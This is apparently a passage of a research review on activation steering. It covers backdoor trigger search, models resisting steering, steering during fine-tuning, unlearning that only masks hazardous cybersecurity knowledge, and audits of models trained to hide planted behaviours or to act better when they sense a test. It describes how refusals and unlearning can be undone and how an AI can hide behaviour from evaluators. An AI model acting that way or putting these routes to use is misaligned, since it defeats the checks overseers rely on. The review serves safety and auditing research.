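Methods for finding an unknown trigger have had mixed results so far. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) presents a scanner that exploits two weaknesses of models with backdoors. Such models tend to memorise the examples used to plant the backdoor, so the scanner can extract some of them. The trigger also produces unusual patterns in the model's attention and output probabilities, which help the scanner reconstruct it.

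Qin, Hua and colleagues used steering to search for backdoor triggers. They assumed that the defender knows the harmful action but not what triggers it, and they considered only triggers with a meaning, such as "the year is 2028", not arbitrary strings. They trained vectors to make the model perform the harmful action without the trigger, then compared these vectors with sparse autoencoder features to infer the trigger's meaning. This worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

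*Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* tested a range of techniques on a benchmark that includes a backdoor designed to evade detection. Some could flag a model as poisoned, but none reliably revealed the backdoor. A trigger-based vector is therefore an option only when a search finds the trigger.

Harabor and colleagues also found that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage that steering does to a model's written answers. Raj had found the same with ordinary vectors, but here the undetected damage can also distort the main result. A model that can no longer write properly cannot write insecure code on command, so steering can seem to have fixed the behaviour when it has only damaged the model's writing. Kil and colleagues described a similar problem with image generators, where classifiers marked meaningless noise as safe.

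### When a model corrects itself under steering

The effect of steering may not last for a whole answer. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.3-70B sometimes interrupts itself with a phrase such as "wait, that's not right" and returns to the user's question, even though the software is still adding the steering vector at every token.

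They asked five models from the Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families to explain 38 everyday and academic subjects. While a model answered, they steered it towards an unrelated sparse autoencoder feature, such as one for culinary terms when the question was about organising closets. They set the strength of each feature so that first attempts would average 30 points out of 100 for relevance. Another language model then split each answer into attempts at phrases where the model corrected itself, and scored each attempt.

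In one example, Llama was supposed to explain how to calculate a probability while steering pushed it towards the topic of body positions. It wrote about standing, sitting and lying down, and this attempt scored 0. Then it wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave an explanation of probability that scored 75. The second attempt still contained a stray reference to Snell's law, which describes how light bends.

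Llama-3.3-70B restarted 7.4% of 4,877 steered answers, and in about half of these its last attempt was better than its first, which gives the paper's headline rate of 3.8%. The rate was below 1% for all four smaller models, which have 2 to 27 billion weights. Without steering, the models never restarted an answer in 7,892 trials. Steering the same Llama model with vectors made by contrasting Wikipedia texts, instead of autoencoder features, gave a similar rate of 3.6%.

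The off-topic text in a steered answer is enough to make the model start again, even when there is no edit to its activations to detect. McKenzie and colleagues tested this by copying the off-topic beginnings of steered answers into an unsteered model and letting it continue. The unsteered model corrected itself 7% to 13.5% of the time, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model in the matching test, and 95% of its corrections succeeded, compared with about 50% for the steered model. This suggests that ongoing steering mostly hinders self-correction.

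It is harder to explain how the model then stays on the subject. For 447 episodes of self-correction, the researchers compared three kinds of steered text:

| Steered text | Relevance score |
|---|---|
| Written from the start of an answer | 8.7 |
| Written after an on-topic passage from the unsteered model | 30.4 |
| Written after the model's own correction | 54.5 |

Having some on-topic text to continue accounts for about half of the improvement. The rest could come from the wording of the correction or from something inside the model that counteracts the vector. The result in the last row may also be partly due to selection, because the paper counts an episode only if the correction succeeded.

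The researchers found 26 autoencoder features that contribute to the behaviour. Setting all of them to zero lowered the rate of successful self-correction from 3.8% to 2.8%, while zeroing random features with similar activity left it roughly unchanged (4.2%). Most of the behaviour remained, so these features are at most part of the mechanism.

Self-correction could protect a model against someone who edits its activations to cause harm. It could also undo helpful steering, since the model can't distinguish helpful edits from harmful ones. For example, if a steering vector makes a model break off a harmful answer and refuse, the refusal becomes part of the text that the model continues from. Because the refusal doesn't satisfy the user's request, the model might "correct" itself by going back to answering it.

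An attacker might also be able to encourage this with an instruction that any chatbot user could type. When McKenzie and colleagues added a prompt instruction telling the model to stop and return to the subject if it noticed itself drifting, Llama's rate of restarts rose from 7.4% to 31.7%, and its rate of successful restarts rose from 3.8% to 14.8%.

Nobody has shown that self-correction works against a safety vector. All the steering in the main experiments pushed the models towards irrelevant subjects, and McKenzie and colleagues list steering on harmful content or honesty as an open question. A refusal is a sensible reply to a harmful request, so it may trigger far fewer corrections than a passage about body positions in an answer about probability. Self-correction also needs moderate steering, because a weak edit leaves little to correct and a strong one sends the model into repetition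 it can't recover from.

The difference between Llama-3.3-70B and the smaller models is a more serious worry for anyone who relies on tests of small models. McKenzie and colleagues cite earlier work on Llama 2 in which Contrastive Activation Addition was less effective in larger models. They tested only five models from two families, so they could not separate the effect of size from the effects of design and training. They also counted only corrections that the model stated, so a model that drifted back to the question without comment would not be counted.

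### Steering during training

A developer who can retrain the model may be able to make a change that lasts after steering stops. Some methods apply the vector only during training. KL-then-steer also combines training with steering, but it trains the model to tolerate a vector that someone will add later.

Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues proposed one such method in *Persona Vectors* (2025). A persona vector is a steering vector for a character trait, which software builds from a written description. The researchers compared two remedies for fine-tuning data that would make a model more malicious, more sycophantic or more inclined to invent facts. A developer can fine-tune as usual and subtract the trait's vector at inference, or add the vector during fine-tuning and remove it at the end.

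Steering a model towards malice during training is meant to keep its weights from learning to produce that malice. Suppose the model can imitate the training data only if its activations have a component of 3 along the "malice" vector, and the component starts at 0. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights until they produce the 3. If the software adds the 3 instead, the weights don't need to change to produce it, and the component goes back to 0 when the vector is removed.

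Subtracting the vector at inference and steering during fine-tuning both reduced the unwanted traits in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Subtracting the vector at inference also lowered MMLU scores, more so with stronger steering, while steering during fine-tuning preserved them better. This makes sense because steering during fine-tuning leaves no edit in place to interfere with exam questions. It also keeps the trait away after the steering stops, which steering at inference can't do. But it has to happen before or during the harmful fine-tuning, so it doesn't help with a trait that a finished model already has.

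Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VSPO*, used steering in the opposite way, to teach a model something it rarely does by itself. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a question, and training makes the better ones more likely. If none of the answers shows the wanted behaviour, there is nothing to reward. VSPO solves this by writing the answers at different steering strengths, for example −0.3, −0.15, 0, 0.15 and 0.3. Each answer then gets

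reward = r + kα

where r is the reward for solving the task, α is the steering strength for that answer and k sets how much the behaviour counts. The software subtracts the average reward of the group and divides by its standard deviation to get the "advantage". Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

In an invented example with k = 1, a correct answer earns r = 1 and a wrong one earns nothing:

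| Steering strength | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | Correct | 0.70 | −0.26 |
| −0.15 | Correct | 0.85 | +0.13 |
| 0 | Correct | 1.00 | +0.53 |
| 0.15 | Wrong | 0.15 | −1.71 |
| 0.3 | Correct | 1.30 | +1.31 |

The model learns most from strongly steered answers that are still correct, and learns to avoid steered answers that are wrong. Training updates the model without the vector, so it should afterwards show the behaviour without steering.

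Zhang and colleagues tested this on mathematics problems and on MMLU-Pro, with four target behaviours: how technical an explanation is, how confident the answer sounds, how long it is, and how well the model resists misleading context. They report that it controlled these behaviours better than a plain reward for them or fine-tuning on a stronger model's answers, with equal or better accuracy. Only resistance to misleading context is close to a safety behaviour.

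The formula rewards an answer for the strength of the steering behind it, whether or not the answer shows the behaviour. Vector labels are often wrong, and training with a mislabelled vector would build the wrong behaviour into the weights. An engineer can turn off a bad vector at inference by setting α to 0, but can undo this kind of training only by restoring the old weights.

### Training can mask too

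Changing a model's weights has a lasting effect, but it doesn't necessarily remove the cause of the behaviour. The clearest evidence comes from unlearning, training meant to make a model forget something dangerous. Shone and Dunlap examined public models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, and concluded that most of the methods appear to hide the knowledge.

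According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), Shone and Dunlap tested the models on WMDP-cyber, a set of 1,987 multiple-choice questions. When asked to pick A, B, C or D, as is normal for this test, some of the unlearned models scored close to 25%, the same as guessing. Shone and Dunlap also removed the letters and compared the probabilities each model gave to the text of the four answers. In 14 of the 23 models, the correct answer still had the highest probability on most of the questions the model had got right before unlearning.

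They then looked at how the training had lowered the scores, and found two main ways:

- Some methods had made the model treat text about cybersecurity as a trigger that scrambles its internal computation. Shone and Dunlap compare this to a backdoor. The methods that did best on the usual test belong to this group.
- Others had blocked the answer on its way out. The correct answer seems to form in the middle layers, and the last layers then suppress it. Neurons that are active on all kinds of text fire 3 to 50 times as strongly as before, and with one method, TAR, hundreds of times.

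Both kinds of masking were fragile. In several models, Shone and Dunlap brought back some of the suppressed answers by returning a few dozen of each model's roughly 460,000 neurons to their earlier state. Two unlearning methods, K-FADE and CUT, had shifted the activations on cybersecurity questions in one shared direction. Removing that direction raised the share of questions on which the correct answer ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%. The same edit removes refusals, so steering can undo some unlearning just as it undoes safety training.

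The other nine models may not have lost the knowledge either. Besides ranking the answer texts, another way to look for it is to train the models further. In 2024, Deeb and Roger fine-tuned unlearned models on some of the facts they were supposed to have forgotten, then asked about other facts that could not be deduced from those. Accuracy returned to 88% of its level before unlearning, according to 凤凰网.

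Even ordinary prompts can recover information that a model was supposed to forget. *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) describes models that passed standard tests of forgetting but revealed the information when Microsoft researchers changed the questions and used strategic prompts. According to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026), the researchers recovered facts in up to 84.3% of tests. Although that is the highest figure rather than an average, it means that some of this unlearning left the cause in place and also failed in new situations.

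Removing the cause seems possible if developers plan for it from the start. Anthropic trained a model so that its knowledge of each of four sensitive subjects, including virology and cybersecurity, went into a separate module. Deleting a module removed the matching ability about as well as leaving that subject out of training, with no loss of general performance. The model also resisted relearning the subject from a small amount of malicious data about as well as a model never trained on it. This works for knowledge that developers can sort by subject before training. It is far from clear how they would sort the examples from which a model learns to flatter or deceive.

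Making a change in behaviour last is different from removing the cause of the behaviour, so a developer has to test for each. Retraining deserves as much suspicion as steering on this point. The main advantage of steering is that people are unlikely to mistake it for a permanent fix.

### Steering as a way to find hidden behaviour

When an engineer steers a model to examine it, the edit only has to last as long as the test, so its temporary effect is not a drawback. If steering brings out a behaviour that ordinary questions don't, the engineer has learned something about the unsteered model.

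Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, measured how much this helps. They trained 56 versions of Llama-3.3-70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or a secret loyalty to a country. They planted each behaviour by training on either conversations that show it or documents that describe it. The models often disclosed their behaviours when asked, so the researchers also trained them not to.

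The investigator was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It could hold ordinary conversations with the suspect model and had one extra tool at a time. At the end it made ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any was right. Each combination of model and tool had 16 runs.

With the steering tool, the investigator saw two replies to each question, one normal and one steered at layer 40. One steering vector came from pairs of honest and dishonest answers, and the other came from comparing ordinary openings with openings that tend to draw out a confession. The table compares the honesty vector with ordinary conversation and the three best tools. In those three, an extra model writes many varied prompts, and the investigator reads all the results.

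| Tool | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| Conversation only | 35.5% |
| Honesty vector | 22.3% |
| Many prompts, with the start of the reply written in advance | 51.6% |
| Many prompts, with the model writing as the user | 53.2% |
| Many prompts, with the model continuing plain text | 58.0% |

The honesty vector made audits less successful on every type of model. The confession vector did better, beating plain conversation on 8 of the 14 behaviours. Steering and the other tools that use a model's internals helped mainly with the easiest targets. On models that learned their behaviour from documents and received the weaker of two kinds of training against confession, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference on models trained on example conversations.

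A tool that produces useful evidence in a separate test can still fail to help the investigator. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the investigator might hardly use the tool, fail to distinguish the evidence from noise, or fail to turn the evidence into a correct guess. The poor result for honesty steering therefore partly reflects the limits of Claude Haiku 4.5 as an investigator, and a better investigator might learn more from the same replies.

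Shone and Dunlap's own auditing experiment supports this, although it differs in other ways too. They used Claude Opus 5.5 to audit small add-ons that modify a model, 58 of them with a hidden behaviour. According to 凤凰网, Claude identified the behaviour in 40% of audits when it could see only the model's output, and in 61% when it could also steer the model along the directions that fine-tuning had changed most. Adding information about individual neurons raised this to 75%.

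The source of the vector probably matters as much as the auditor. Using an honesty vector relies on the guess that a model with a secret will show internal signs of dishonesty. Shone and Dunlap derived their directions from the fine-tuning change that had planted the behaviour, much as the backdoor study derived its direction from the trigger. Computing Shone and Dunlap's directions requires a copy of the model from before fine-tuning, which an outside auditor may not have.

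Steering can also test whether a model is able to show a trait that it does not show by default. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, tried to make vectors for 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. They sorted the traits into those a model shows by default, those it shows only under steering, and those that resist the method. In Qwen3-8B, 24 traits were defaults, 28 appeared only under steering and one resisted. In gpt-oss-20b, the numbers were 29, 18 and 6.

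One of the resistant traits in gpt-oss-20b was "evil". The usual way of making a vector requires examples of the model being evil, which it refused to write. The researchers instead made the vector from a fine-tuned variant that did comply. Adding this vector to the original model brought out the trait, and the refusals that remained appeared in the model's written reasoning.

This looks like another case of masking, in which safety training had blocked a trait without removing it, but it isn't proof. Hewitt's experiments showed that a suitable vector can push a model into many kinds of behaviour, so a successful vector may add something the original model didn't have. That is less likely here because the vector came from a closely related model and wasn't optimised for the purpose, but it can't be ruled out.

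### Suppressing a model's sense of being tested

A more basic problem for auditors is that a model may behave well because it recognises the test. Auditors may be able to detect this by reading the model's written reasoning, but this method is becoming less reliable. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

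Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. They used this method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases in which the model's activations showed that it believed it was being evaluated, although it did not say so.

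Steering can also weaken a model's recognition that it is being tested, to see whether its behaviour changes. In safety tests reported in the system card of Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), Anthropic steered the model away from internal representations of being tested, and in some cases it then misbehaved more often. An audit of only the unsteered model would have made it look somewhat safer than it was.

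A rise in misbehaviour like this can have two causes. The model may have behaved well because it recognised the test, or the edit may have weakened its safeguards directly, as the JSON vector did in Xiong and colleagues' experiments. Steering the model equally far in other directions would help to distinguish these causes. A result with no rise in misbehaviour is also inconclusive, because the vector may have captured only part of how the model recognises a test.
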